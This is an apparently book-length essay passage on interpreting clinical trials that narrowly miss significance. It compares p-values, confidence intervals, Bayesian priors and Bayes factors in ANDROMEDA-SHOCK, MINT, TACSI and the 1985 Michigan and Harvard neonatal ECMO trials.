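Hernández, Ospina-Tascón and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of a Resuscitation Strategy Targeting Peripheral Perfusion Status vs Serum Lactate*, compared capillary refill and lactate as guides to treatment in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial of 424 patients at 28 hospitals in five South American countries. For eight hours, doctors adjusted treatment until capillary refill was normal in one group, and until lactate was normal or falling quickly in the other. In the capillary refill group, 74 of 212 patients (34.9%)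 had died by day 28, compared with 92 of 212 (43.4%) in the lactate group. The hazard ratio was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.02, p = 0.06). Hernández and colleagues concluded that the capillary refill strategy "did not reduce all-cause 28-day mortality".

### "Did not reduce"

Elsewhere in the same paper, Hernández and colleagues wrote that the strategy did not result in *significantly* lower mortality. That is correct, and it is a much weaker claim. On the log scale, the published interval gives:

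estimate = (−0.598 + 0.020) / 2 = −0.289

standard error = (0.020 + 0.598) / 3.92 = 0.158

distance from no effect = 0.289 / 0.158 = 1.83 standard errors

On the log scale, a hazard ratio of 0.56 is as far below the estimate as 1, which means no effect, is above it. The data therefore fit a 44% cut in the hazard of death as well as they fit no effect, and they fit every hazard ratio in between better.

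The investigators had planned the trial to detect a fall in mortality from 45% to 30%. The observed reduction was 8.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 18.2 points to an increase of 1.2. That interval includes a 15-point reduction, so the trial did not rule out even the effect it was designed to detect.

The trial was also too small to detect a smaller benefit reliably. If capillary refill monitoring really cut the hazard by a quarter, a trial with this standard error would reach significance only about 45% of the time. Hernández and colleagues acknowledged that the trial may have been underpowered and that they had based its sample size mainly on small observational studies.

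Corradi, Tavazzi and colleagues (2020), in *When data interpretation should not rely on the magnitude of P values*, warned that the phrase "did not reduce" could lead readers to label the trial negative. The warning is sound, but their list of features of the Bayesian approach describes the p-value as the probability of the null hypothesis. Under that common misreading, p = 0.06 would mean a 94% probability that the strategy has some effect.

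### Half the p-value

There is a legitimate way to get from this p-value to a probability about the treatment, but it needs a flat prior and it answers a different question. With a flat prior on the log hazard ratio, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on −0.289 with a standard deviation of 0.158. Harm means a true value above zero. Write Φ(*x*) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations from its centre. Then:

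probability of harm, given the estimate = 1 − Φ(0.289/0.158) = 0.03

one-sided p-value, assuming no effect = Φ(−0.289/0.158) = 0.03

The two are equal because the normal curve is symmetrical, which is also why severity matched the flat-prior posterior in GREAT. The one-sided p-value is half the usual two-sided one, so a reader with a flat prior can halve the published 0.06 and conclude that there is a 0.97 probability that the strategy lowers mortality.

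Greenland and Poole (2013) trace this identity to writers before Fisher, including William Gosset, who invented the *t* test. It applies to the direction of an effect, not to the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero. Casella and Berger (1987) note that the p-value and the posterior probability can differ greatly for a hypothesis that specifies a single value, and that most comparisons had found that the p-value overstates the evidence against such a hypothesis.

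Greenland and Poole also show that, for any prior symmetric around a single peak at no effect, half the p-value is approximately the lowest possible probability that the estimate points in the wrong direction. A reader with such a prior should therefore put the probability of harm in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK at 3% or more. The sceptical prior used for GREAT, applied here to the hazard ratio, gives a 5% probability of harm.

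The gap can be much wider when large effects are implausible. *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (Gelman, 2015) discusses a survey in which attractive parents appeared to have more daughters. After allowing for the many possible comparisons, Gelman puts the p-value at about 0.2. With a flat prior, this gives a 90% probability that the pattern is real. But known influences on the sex ratio, such as the mother's age, shift the share of girls by less than half a percentage point, and a prior that takes this into account lowers the probability to about 60%. Gelman expects that fewer than 90% of the claims given a 90% probability in this way would be true.

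David Spiegelhalter, who criticised the trial's published conclusion, called the flat prior "rather naive" because treatments for septic shock have a long record of failure. He preferred a sceptical prior that reduced the probability of benefit from 97% to 92%. A prior with 95% of its probability on hazard ratios between about 0.7 and 1.4 would have that effect.

### Better than harm, or better than nothing?

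Both of Spiegelhalter's figures divide all the probability between benefit and harm, leaving none for a treatment that makes no difference. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau object to this in *David Spiegelhalter’s Gullible Skeptic, and a Bayesian “Hard-Nosed Skeptic” Reanalysis*. A doctor who doubts a new way of monitoring patients usually suspects that it achieves nothing, and rarely that it kills them, so ruling out harm does little to answer the doubt.

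Wagenmakers and Gronau therefore used Bayes factors to compare three hypotheses: the strategy helps, it harms, or it has no effect. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, with each probability averaged over the effect sizes its hypothesis allows. The data were about 26 times as probable if the strategy helps as if it harms, but only 1.83 times as probable as if it has no effect. Someone who gave "helps" and "has no effect" a 50% chance each before the trial would give "helps" just under 65% afterwards.

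The second factor is low partly because "helps" covers effects of every size, including very large ones under which these results were unlikely. Wagenmakers and Gronau tried many other priors to see how much this mattered. In their view, even a prior chosen after the fact to match the observed effect would not have made the evidence compelling.

Spiegelhalter leaves out "no effect" because he thinks every treatment must have some average effect, even if it is tiny and clinically unimportant. Wagenmakers and Gronau reply that replacing the exact zero with a narrow band of trivial effects hardly changes the Bayes factor. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. The 0.97 probability of "any benefit" includes benefits too small for anyone to care about, so a sceptic can accept it and still doubt that the strategy is worth adopting. Both sides also agreed that the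 data favour the strategy but do not establish that it works.

### Four priors and a second model

Zampieri, Damiani and colleagues (2020), a team that included several of the original investigators, reanalysed the trial with four priors in *Effects of a Resuscitation Strategy Targeting Peripheral Perfusion Status versus Serum Lactate*. They reported that the probability of lower mortality was above 90% under all four priors at 28 days, and under all but the pessimistic prior at 90 days. The gap between the groups had narrowed from 18 deaths to 12 by then.

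The priors were normal distributions for the log odds ratio, and *Bayesian reanalysis of ANDROMEDA-SHOCK* (2024), a blog post, lists their settings. The optimistic prior had a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, corresponding to an odds ratio of 0.67 and a 15% chance of harm. It was more cautious than the trial's sample size calculation, which assumed an odds ratio of 0.52. The pessimistic prior had a mean of +0.4 and the same standard deviation. The neutral prior had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the "null" prior was flat.

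Zampieri and colleagues also changed the statistical model. The original analysis compared the rates of death over time and gave p = 0.06. The new analysis used logistic regression to compare the odds of death by day 28, and gave an odds ratio of 0.61, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.92 and p = 0.022. The raw counts give a weaker result, an odds ratio of 0.70 with an interval from 0.47 to 1.03. The two odds ratios differ because the regression includes other terms.

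The weighted-average approximation used for GREAT also shows how much each choice contributes here. For the optimistic prior, it gives a credible interval of about 0.41 to 0.90, which matches the published interval.

| Prior (95% range for the odds ratio) | Benefit, regression | Odds cut by 20% or more, regression | Odds halved, regression | Benefit, raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (0.31 to 1.45) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
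| Neutral (0.37 to 2.75) | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Flat | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| Pessimistic (0.68 to 3.26) | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

With the raw counts, the pessimistic prior gives a probability of benefit below 90%. The finding that benefit is over 90% probable "for all priors" therefore depends on the regression adjustment as well as the data. Such adjustment can improve an analysis, but readers who compare only the results for different priors will not see how much the answer depends on the choice of model.

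Yarnell, Granton and Tomlinson (2020), in *Bayesian Analysis in Critical Care Medicine*, praised the range of priors and found such probabilities particularly useful in intensive care, where a trial can miss significance even though a benefit remains very likely. Smith (2019), in *ANDROMEDA-SHOCK*, asked clinicians more bluntly which of the two groups they would want to be in. A probability well above one half may be enough for a patient choosing between two cheap and similarly safe ways of monitoring treatment, but a hospital that has to retrain its staff could reasonably require a higher one.

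### "There is a low probability that it halves deaths"

"Halving" here means a true hazard ratio of 0.5 or less, which is below the interval's lower limit of 0.55. A ratio of exactly 0.5 lies (0.693 − 0.289)/0.158 = 2.56 standard errors from the estimate on the log scale, which gives p = 0.01. The interval therefore licenses the statement that halving fits these data poorly.

To see why a low probability does not follow, compare halving with a specific alternative. The height of a normal likelihood at a distance of *d* standard errors from the estimate is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2):

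no effect: exp(−1.83²/2) = 0.19

exact halving: exp(−2.56²/2) = 0.04

Before rounding, the ratio is 5.0, so the data favour no effect over an exact halving of the hazard by about 5 to 1. That is far less than a p-value of 0.01 might suggest. The p-value reflects how badly halving fits on its own, whereas the ratio compares halving with no effect, which does not fit well either. The data favour the best-fitting hazard ratio, 0.75, over halving by about 27 to 1.

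Now take someone who was 90% sure before the trial that the strategy exactly halves the hazard, and gave the other 10% to no effect. The prior odds were 9 to 1 in favour of halving. Dividing by 5 leaves odds of 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%. This person has seen a 95% confidence interval that excludes halving, has applied Bayes's theorem correctly, and still thinks that halving is more likely than not. Other starting points lead elsewhere:

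| Probability of exact halving before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|
| 90% | 64% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.2% |

The 90% prior is peculiar, mainly because it allows nothing between a halving and no effect. Suppose the same enthusiast had given 80% to a halving, 10% to no effect and 10% to a cut of one quarter. The probability of a halving would then drop to 20%, because most of the belief would move to the one-quarter cut, which fits the data best.

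More ordinary priors make the sentence true. With a flat prior on the log hazard ratio, the probability of halving is 0.5%. Zampieri and colleagues' optimistic prior, applied to the hazard ratio, gives halving a 23% probability before the trial and about 0.4% after it. Most readers would therefore be right to think that halving is improbable, but they would be relying on a prior, and they could not tell this from the interval.

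The table of four priors seems to contradict this partly because the 0.23 probability of halving under its flat prior refers to the *odds* of death. If 43.4% of patients die under lactate monitoring, halving the odds would bring mortality down to 27.7%, halving the hazard to 24.8% and halving the risk to 21.7%. These figures differ so much because deaths are common in septic shock. The regression accounts for much of the remaining difference, since the raw counts with a flat prior give a 5% probability that the odds halved.

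A halving of the hazard also looked possible for some patients. Among those with less severe organ failure at the start, the hazard ratio was 0.46, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.78. Among the sicker patients it was 0.98. The investigators had planned this comparison, and the difference between the two groups had p = 0.03. But it was one of five such comparisons, and if there were no real differences, five independent comparisons would have a 14% chance of producing at least one p-value that low. Hernández and colleagues were right to call for confirmation.

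### The larger trial

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, which appeared in 2025, differed from the first trial in both its treatment and its comparison group. Doctors again aimed for normal capillary refill, but they now chose each step according to the individual patient's circulation, an approach Critical Care Reviews calls "physiology first". The comparison group received usual care instead of lactate-guided treatment. The Critical Care Reviews editorial *faith evidence and the stars* explains the reasoning behind the change. It interprets the many null results in septic shock as evidence against treating all patients alike, not against resuscitation itself.

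The main outcome changed too. The investigators compared each patient in one group with each patient in the other. A survivor won against a patient who had died. If death did not separate the two, the patient who needed fewer days of organ support won, and if that was also equal, the one with the shorter hospital stay won. The capillary refill group did better by this measure, mostly because its patients needed organ support for less time. Almost the same share of patients died in each group.

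Someone who had said "97%" in 2019 might seem to have been wrong. A calculation with round numbers shows how far equal death rates should move them. Imagine a second trial with 1,400 patients in which 27% of each group die, and combine it with the raw counts from 2019, using a flat prior:

first trial: log odds ratio = −0.358, standard error 0.200

second trial: log odds ratio = 0, standard error 0.120

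combined: log odds ratio = −0.095, standard error 0.103

The combined odds ratio is 0.91, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 1.11, and the probability of benefit falls from 0.96 to 0.82. The likely size of the benefit shrinks much more than the probability of any benefit. The two results differ by 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so they are less contradictory than they look.

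This calculation assumes that both trials measured the same effect, which is doubtful. Treatment guided by capillary refill could be better than treatment guided by lactate but no better than usual care in 2025, especially if doctors who had read the first trial were already checking capillary refill. Mortality was also high in the first trial, and a strategy may save more lives where more patients are at risk of dying.

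One later trial cannot show that a probability of 97% was a mistake. If a statistician makes a hundred well-founded statements of this kind, about three of the treatments should turn out not to help. Only a long series of such statements, checked against later evidence, could show that flat priors overstate the probability of benefit. A single trial does supply new data, and anyone who held the earlier posterior should now use it as a prior, with as much weight as the similarity of the two trials justifies.

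### MINT: any benefit and a worthwhile one

In July 2026 the MINT trial, which also narrowly missed significance, was reanalysed in the same way. MINT compared two blood transfusion strategies for anaemic patients who had had a heart attack. Under the restrictive strategy, doctors waited to transfuse until haemoglobin fell below 7 to 8 grams per decilitre, while under the liberal one they kept it above 10. Death or another heart attack within 30 days was more common under the restrictive strategy. The risk ratio for restrictive versus liberal transfusion was 1.15 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.34, p = 0.07), where a value above 1 favours the liberal strategy.

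The reanalysis used a neutral prior and one leaning towards each strategy. AJMC's *New MINT Trial Analysis Favors Liberal Transfusion After MI* (2026) gives the resulting ranges:

| Effect of liberal transfusion | Any difference | At least 1 patient in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths or heart attacks | 89.1% to 98.8% | 62.7% to 90.4% |
| More heart failure | 60.6% to 80.0% | 13.3% to 29.3% |

The headline probability of 98.8% comes from combining the most favourable prior with the least demanding claim. For a reader whose prior favoured restrictive transfusion and who wanted to prevent at least one event per 100 patients, the probability would be 62.7%.

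In this trial, the probability of benefit falls quickly as the claimed benefit grows. Albuquerque (2024), in *The Application of Bayesian Analytical Methods to Cardiovascular Clinical Trials*, lists 295 events among 1,749 patients under the restrictive strategy and 255 among 1,755 under the liberal one. The difference is 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. With a flat prior, the probability that liberal transfusion prevents any events is 0.97. The probability that it prevents at least one event per 100 patients is 0.86, falling to 0.61 for at least two and 0.30 for at least three.

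Where to draw the line is a medical question that depends on the harms. *Bayesian Post Hoc Analysis of MINT Trial Favors Liberal Transfusion Strategy* (2026), from AABB, an American association for transfusion medicine, reports that under the neutral prior, transfusing 200 patients liberally would prevent about five deaths or heart attacks and cause about one extra case of heart failure. Separate confidence intervals for these two outcomes would not, by themselves, give a doctor the probability that the trade-off is worth making.

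Albuquerque had already analysed MINT in another way, using a prior built from three earlier trials. These trials were small or found effects in different directions, so the prior was very wide and centred almost exactly on no effect. A prior built from published data is easy to defend, but this one had little influence because it carried only about 3% of the weight that MINT did. Combining the two by the usual weighted average leaves the probability of benefit at 0.97.

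### Reanalysing the near misses

Critics suspect that nobody would have reanalysed ANDROMEDA-SHOCK if p had been 0.04. In *The Bayesian approach*, Franchi, Biuzzi and colleagues (2020) set out the objection that Bayesian analysis is used to boost trials that fall just short of significance, and that researchers choose the priors when they already know the result. Franchi and colleagues reply that priors shrink results at least as often as they boost them, because priors pull unrealistic effects back towards what is clinically plausible.

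Zampieri, Casey and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bayesian Methods to Augment the Interpretation of Critical Care Trials*, accept that priors chosen after the fact can bias the answer, so they propose a standard set for every reanalysis. The set includes at least one sceptical, one optimistic and one pessimistic prior, with the last two centred equally far from no effect. The sceptical prior should get most of the emphasis, because a trial is ethical only if the profession does not already know which treatment is better.

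A standard set of priors does not determine which model analysts use. For ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, moving from the planned analysis to logistic regression changed p from 0.06 to 0.022 without any prior. Franchi and colleagues treat this as a warning about p-values, but it applies equally to Bayesian reanalysis, because those results also depend on the model the analysts choose.

It also leaves open which trials are reanalysed. To a frequentist, a second way to declare a benefit raises the type I error rate. Suppose researchers declare a benefit if the trial is significant at the usual level or, failing that, if a flat prior gives a probability of benefit above 95%. By the identity above, the second condition is the same as a one-sided p-value below 0.05. The combined rule would declare a benefit for 5% of useless treatments instead of 2.5%. Requiring a probability above 90% under all four of Zampieri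 and colleagues' priors is much stricter, because the pessimistic prior must also meet the threshold. In trials of this size, only 2% to 3% of useless treatments would pass.

A Bayesian can answer, as with stopping rules, that the researchers' reasons do not change what the data show. That is true of any single trial, but not of the literature as a whole. If only trials that narrowly miss significance get a Bayesian analysis, readers will see many disappointing results made to look stronger and hardly any successful ones made to look weaker. GREAT was significant, yet under the sceptical prior its probability of benefit was 0.92, lower than the 0.95 that the same prior gives for ANDROMEDA-SHOCK's hazard ratio.

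Some reanalyses are discouraging. The TACSI trial tested whether adding ticagrelor to aspirin for a year after coronary bypass surgery prevents deaths, heart attacks, strokes and repeat procedures. The hazard ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.56, so this result was also "not significant". Sartipy, Heuts and colleagues (2026), in *Ticagrelor Plus Aspirin for 1 Year After Coronary Surgery*, calculated a 39% probability of any benefit and a 6% probability of preventing at least one event per 100 patients. Even an enthusiastic prior raised the second figure only to 8%. An increase in major bleeding was almost certain. They had not planned this analysis in advance either, and they state that it is at risk of confirmation bias.

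## The 1985 infant ECMO trial: what twelve patients can show

A trial of a heart-lung machine for newborn babies, published in 1985, had twelve patients and one death, compared with 166 deaths in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK. Frequentists could not agree on its p-value, and the Bayesian probability that the machine halves the risk of death can take almost any value. In this section, "halving" refers to the risk of death unless the text mentions the odds.

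Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over the work of failing lungs. A pump draws blood from a large vein, passes it across a membrane that adds oxygen, and returns it to the body, so the lungs can rest for several days. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, tested it at the University of Michigan on infants they thought had at least an 80% chance of dying if treated with ventilators and drugs. In earlier studies without a control group, 28 of 40 dying infants of similar weight had survived on ECMO. The philosopher John Worrall writes in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine* (2008) that the doctors had qualms about withholding ECMO from anyone, but felt that only a trial with some randomisation would convince the profession.

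Their compromise was a method called "randomised play-the-winner". It starts with an urn holding one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. A ball drawn at random decides each infant's treatment and then goes back in the urn. If an infant survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, the statistician adds an ECMO ball. If an infant dies on ECMO or survives on conventional treatment, the statistician adds a conventional-treatment ball. Randomisation ends when ten balls of one type have been added, and later infants receive the treatment that did better.

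The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, which raised the odds of drawing ECMO to 3 to 1. The next eight draws were all for ECMO, and all eight infants survived. Two more then received ECMO under the stopping rule and also survived. In total, all eleven infants on ECMO survived, and the one infant on conventional treatment died. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) cites critics who said that the one control was the most severely ill infant in the study.

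Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the probability that ECMO is the better treatment "is 1.0". They assumed that 90% of infants die on conventional treatment and that ECMO lowers this rate by at least 40 percentage points, in which case the urn procedure would almost certainly select ECMO. They calculated the probability of the trial's result if ECMO is much better, but presented it as the probability that ECMO is better.

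### Five p-values for twelve infants

Fisher's exact test, the usual frequentist test for small tables of counts, takes the totals as given. Here, one of the twelve infants received conventional treatment and one died. If ECMO makes no difference and every infant was equally likely to be the control, the probability that the infant who died was the control is 1/12. This gives p = 0.083, the smallest value possible with these totals.

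But the infants were not equally likely to be the control, because the urn's contents changed as the trial went on. L. J. Wei, who had helped to devise the urn method, took this into account in 1988. He treated each infant's outcome as fixed, so that if ECMO makes no difference, the second infant would have died on either treatment and the others would have lived. He then asked how often the urn would give ECMO to all eleven survivors. It can happen in two ways:

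second infant on conventional treatment: 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 1/26

all twelve infants on ECMO: 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 × … × 11/13 = 1/78

The sum is 0.051. This calculation treats all twelve infants' treatments as urn draws, although the stopping rule determined the last two. With only the ten randomised infants, the same method gives 0.064.

Begg (1990), in *On inferences from Wei's biased coin design for clinical trials*, showed that other defensible choices lead to very different answers:

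| What the calculation treats as fixed | How infants get their treatment | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Each infant's outcome | A fair coin | 0.001 |
| Each infant's outcome | The urn | 0.051 |
| One control, one death | Every infant equally likely to be the control | 0.083 |
| One control, one death | The urn | 0.28 |
| One control, and the death of the second infant | The urn | 0.62 |

The 0.62 is so high, even though every infant on ECMO lived, because of how the urn works. If the only control had survived, or an infant on ECMO had died, the urn would have gained a ball for conventional treatment, making further controls more likely. So if a trial ends with just one control, that control probably died, even if the treatments are equally good. Given that the second infant died and that there was exactly one control, the chance that the second infant was the control is 66/107, or 0.62.

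Treating the number of controls as fixed is harmless in most trials, because the group sizes reveal nothing about the treatment. Here the ECMO group grew to eleven because infants on ECMO kept surviving, so fixing the totals discards evidence, which is a good reason to distrust the 0.62. Wei's 0.051 is also flawed, because its calculation counts a hypothetical trial with no controls, in which all twelve infants received ECMO and one died, as equally strong evidence for ECMO. Begg called the discrepancies serious and thought that both the urn and such a small sample were unsuitable for an important medical trial.

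### Why the likelihood ignores the urn

Write *s* for the survival rate on ECMO and *t* for the survival rate on conventional treatment. The probability of everything that happened, including the draws, begins

(1/2 × *s*) × (1/3 × (1 − *t*)) × (3/4 × *s*) × (4/5 × *s*) × …

The fractions come from the urn and don't depend on the survival rates, so they can be collected into one constant, which leaves a likelihood proportional to *s*¹¹(1 − *t*). Assigning the infants by a fair coin, or planning to treat exactly eleven with ECMO and one without, would have changed only the constant.

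According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence in the data about the unknown rates lies in the likelihood, and multiplying the likelihood by a constant does not change that evidence. Bayesian analysis satisfies this principle because the constant cancels when the posterior is rescaled to total 1. A p-value violates it by including the probabilities of results that did not occur, and the trial's design determines which results those are.

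The stopping rule has the same effect. Under the rule that Bartlett and colleagues describe, the trial could have randomised between 10 and 19 infants. Ware describes the total as fixed in advance at ten. With these data, both rules stop at the tenth infant and give the same likelihood. But a p-value under Bartlett's rule also has to account for possible results in trials that continued past the tenth infant, so a frequentist needs to know which description is right.

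Donald Berry, a Bayesian statistician who commented on Ware's paper, thought this was a fatal weakness. Ware and a colleague had complained that the Michigan rule had a type I error rate of 50%, because it picks whichever treatment does better and so would choose a useless new one half the time. Berry replied that the rate would still have been 50% if equal numbers of infants had received each treatment and all had lived on one and died on the other. In *Rejoinder*, Ware (1989) answered that hospitals using such a rule would often adopt therapies that do not help. Berry is right that the 50% does not measure the evidence in this trial, but his objection does not answer Ware's concern about what happens when many hospitals choose treatments this way.

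A Bayesian can ignore the urn in this trial because its contents depended only on recorded outcomes. If doctors had steered the sickest infants towards one treatment, a Bayesian would have to model how they did it. The design also determines what data there are to analyse. Bartlett and colleagues later thought that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better, because it would probably have given them more than one control.

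### Exact intervals for eleven out of eleven

The exact interval used for the vaccine trials works for these counts too. With eleven survivors out of eleven, the lower 95% limit is the survival rate at which such a perfect record would occur only 2.5% of the time. With a uniform prior, which is flat from 0% to 100%, the posterior probability that the rate is below *s* is *s*¹²:

exact confidence limit: *s*¹¹ = 0.025, so *s* = 71.5%

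credible limit: *s*¹² = 0.025, so *s* = 73.5%

The prior has the same effect on this limit as one more survivor. The two kinds of interval differ more for the single control infant. The exact interval for survival runs from 0% to 97.5%, and the credible interval from 1% to 84%. Both are too wide to show much about survival without ECMO. The ECMO interval is exact only if the number of infants on ECMO was fixed at eleven beforehand, and the urn design did not fix it.

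When nobody in a group has the event, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients dies, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the risk of death is about 3/*n*. The exact limit solves (1 − risk)ⁿ = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 100 patients the rule gives 3%, which is nearly exact. For 11 it gives 27%, against an exact 24%. (The two-sided interval above allows a risk of up to 28.5% because it leaves only 2.5% in that tail.)

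The trial's main assumption was that nearly all of Michigan's infants would have died without ECMO. Ware notes that *Pediatrics* published the Michigan results along with a report from another hospital, where all 15 infants with the same condition had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation. By the rule of three, their risk of death could have been as high as 20%, but not plausibly 80% or 90%. Those infants may have been less ill, but the report still made the trial's assumption harder to take for granted.

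As in the vaccine trials, whole-number counts make exact intervals wider than they need to be. Suppose the true survival rate is 90% and eleven infants receive the treatment. Coverage is then the probability of getting a survivor count whose interval contains 90%. If the intervals for eight or more survivors contain 90%, coverage is 98.1%. If only the intervals for nine or more do, coverage falls to 91.0%. No cutoff gives exactly 95%, so the exact method uses eight to keep coverage from falling below 95%.

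The normal approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when all eleven of eleven infants survive, because the standard error is then zero and the interval is the single value 100%. If the true survival rate is 90%, this happens in 31% of trials of eleven infants, and the interval excludes the true rate each time. At that survival rate, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate in only 68% of trials. Lawrence Brown, Tony Cai and Anirban DasGupta showed in 2001 that the approximation's coverage stays erratic in much larger samples than textbooks had suggested.

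The most important interval is for the odds ratio of death, comparing ECMO with control. Given one death among the twelve infants, and ignoring the urn used to assign treatments, the probability that the single control infant is the one who dies is 1/(1 + 11 × odds ratio). This probability is above 2.5% for every odds ratio up to 3.5, so the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.5. The data are therefore compatible with ECMO preventing every death and also with ECMO more than tripling the odds of death.

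### The probability that ECMO halves the risk

A Bayesian can get a much more definite answer from the same infants. Start with independent uniform priors on the two risks of death. If the risk on conventional treatment is *c*, the prior probability that the risk on ECMO is at most half of that is *c*/2. Averaged over all values of *c* from 0 to 1:

before the trial: ∫ *c*/2 d*c* = 0.25

After eleven survivors, the probability that ECMO's risk is at most *c*/2 becomes 1 − (1 − *c*/2)¹². The control's death changes the density of *c* from 1 to 2*c*:

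after the trial: ∫ 2*c* × [1 − (1 − *c*/2)¹²] d*c* = 0.96

The probability of any benefit is 0.99, even though the trial's confidence interval for the odds ratio reached 3.5. Most of this apparently strong evidence does not come from a comparison between infants. The following figures add the data in two steps. The second row uses Beta(1, 4) priors, which have an average risk of 20%. The third keeps the uniform prior for ECMO and bases the prior for conventional treatment on 13 infants at two Harvard hospitals in 1982 and 1983, 11 of whom died on conventional treatment.

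| Prior for the risk of death | Halving, before the trial | After the eleven on ECMO | After the control as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform for both treatments | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Beta(1, 4) for both treatments | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Uniform for ECMO, Harvard records for conventional | 0.40 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

With uniform priors on both death rates, the probability that ECMO at least halves the death rate is already 0.85 before the one control infant's result is included. The prior for conventional treatment takes the place of the missing control group. It assumes that conventional treatment kills half of such infants on average, and eleven survivors in a row on ECMO are impressive by comparison. Few people who choose a uniform prior to seem neutral would realise they had assumed this.

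The sceptical prior from the GREAT analysis puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 0.5 and 2. By Spiegelhalter's conversion, it carries as much information as a trial with about 32 deaths, and the Michigan trial had one. The probability that this one death would be the conventionally treated infant's is 1/(1 + 11 × odds ratio). Updating the prior with this formula raises the probability that ECMO is beneficial from 0.50 to 0.63, and the probability that it at least halves the *odds* of death from 0.025 to 0.05.

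How much a sceptic can learn from twelve infants also depends on what the sceptic believes about conventional treatment. The formula leaves this out because it uses only the comparison within the trial. Suppose the same sceptic is certain that 80% of these infants die without ECMO. Eleven survivors are then very surprising unless ECMO works, so the probability that it halves the odds of death rises to about 0.7, and some benefit is almost certain. Opinions about how infants fare without ECMO can therefore matter more than opinions about ECMO itself. Bartlett and colleagues made much the same point in frequentist terms when they wrote that conclusions could be drawn only if their entry criteria really identified infants at high risk of dying.

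Ten more infants who met the criteria after the trial ended provided some further evidence. Eight received ECMO and lived, and the two who did not receive it died. Together with the 11 survivors treated with ECMO in the trial, that makes 19 survivors out of 19, which gives a one-sided 99% lower limit of 78.5% for survival on ECMO, far above the rates recorded before ECMO. This frequentist argument uses no prior distribution, but it relies on the same historical death rates as the Bayesian one, and the last ten infants were not randomly assigned.

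The choice of outcome matters as much as the prior. The trial counted infants as survivors if they left hospital alive. Three of the eleven ECMO infants died later, two of them from conditions that doctors had not diagnosed before starting ECMO. If those three count as deaths, Fisher's test gives p = 0.33, and the probability under uniform priors that ECMO at least halves the risk of death drops from 0.96 to 0.58.

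### The Harvard trial

Ware and his medical colleagues in Boston did not think the Michigan results justified routine use of ECMO, which is invasive and which they feared could cause brain haemorrhage. Their trial began in 1986 and randomised infants evenly, in blocks of four, until four infants had died on one of the treatments. All later infants would receive the other treatment.

The fourth death came with the nineteenth infant. Six of ten infants had survived on conventional treatment and all nine on ECMO, so Fisher's test gave p = 0.054. Because infants were randomised in blocks, the twentieth was bound to receive ECMO, and including that infant gave p = 0.043. In the second phase, which was not randomised, 19 of 20 infants survived on ECMO.

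The doctors had planned for 20% survival under conventional treatment and saw 60%. The Harvard records had probably made the danger look greater than it was, because Ware and his colleagues had searched them for groups with high mortality. A prior built from those records, like the one in the third row above, would have been narrow and misleading.

The ten controls also show how a stopping rule can change a p-value without changing the likelihood. At a true survival rate of 20%, the probability of six or more survivors is 0.006 if the plan was to enrol exactly ten controls, and 0.003 if the plan was to continue until the fourth death.

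Ware used a Bayesian calculation to decide whether further randomisation would have been ethical. His prior gave a probability of one third each to ECMO being better than, equal to or worse than conventional treatment. After the first 19 infants, the posterior probabilities were 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. With a prior based on the Harvard records, the probability that ECMO was better rose to 0.996. He concluded that it would be hard to justify giving more infants conventional treatment.

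Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *Comment*, objected that two priors were too few and that Ware had stressed the wrong number. Ware emphasised the 0.01 probability that ECMO was worse. But doctors would presumably choose the less invasive treatment if the two were equally good, so Kass and Greenhouse thought the relevant figure was the 0.11 probability that ECMO was no better.

Kass and Greenhouse tried 84 priors on the same 19 infants. The priors they considered most suitable for a cautious sceptic gave a probability of about 95% that ECMO was better, and about 90% that it improved the odds of survival by a ratio of at least 3 to 2. A pessimist who began with a 75% probability that ECMO was worse ended with a 67% probability that it was better. They judged the evidence probably strong enough to stop randomising, though by no means overwhelming.

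Their results were much less stable when they tested the hypothesis that ECMO makes exactly no difference. Depending on the prior, the Bayes factor ranged from nearly 16 to 1 against that hypothesis to 2 to 1 in its favour. The 2 to 1 result came from a prior wide enough to allow very large effects. They preferred estimating the effect to testing this hypothesis, because they doubted that two such different treatments could have identical survival rates.

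Frequentists had trouble with the Harvard design as well. Ware used a large-sample approximation on all 39 infants and found, with 95% confidence, that ECMO raised survival by at least 13 percentage points. Lin and Wei (1989), in *Comment*, simulated the design 100,000 times for each of several pairs of survival rates. Depending on the pair, the approximate 95% limits were correct 89% to 100% of the time. Their exact calculation, which took the design into account, lowered the 95% limit to 3.5 points. The 99% limit was −18 points, which would mean that ECMO reduced survival.

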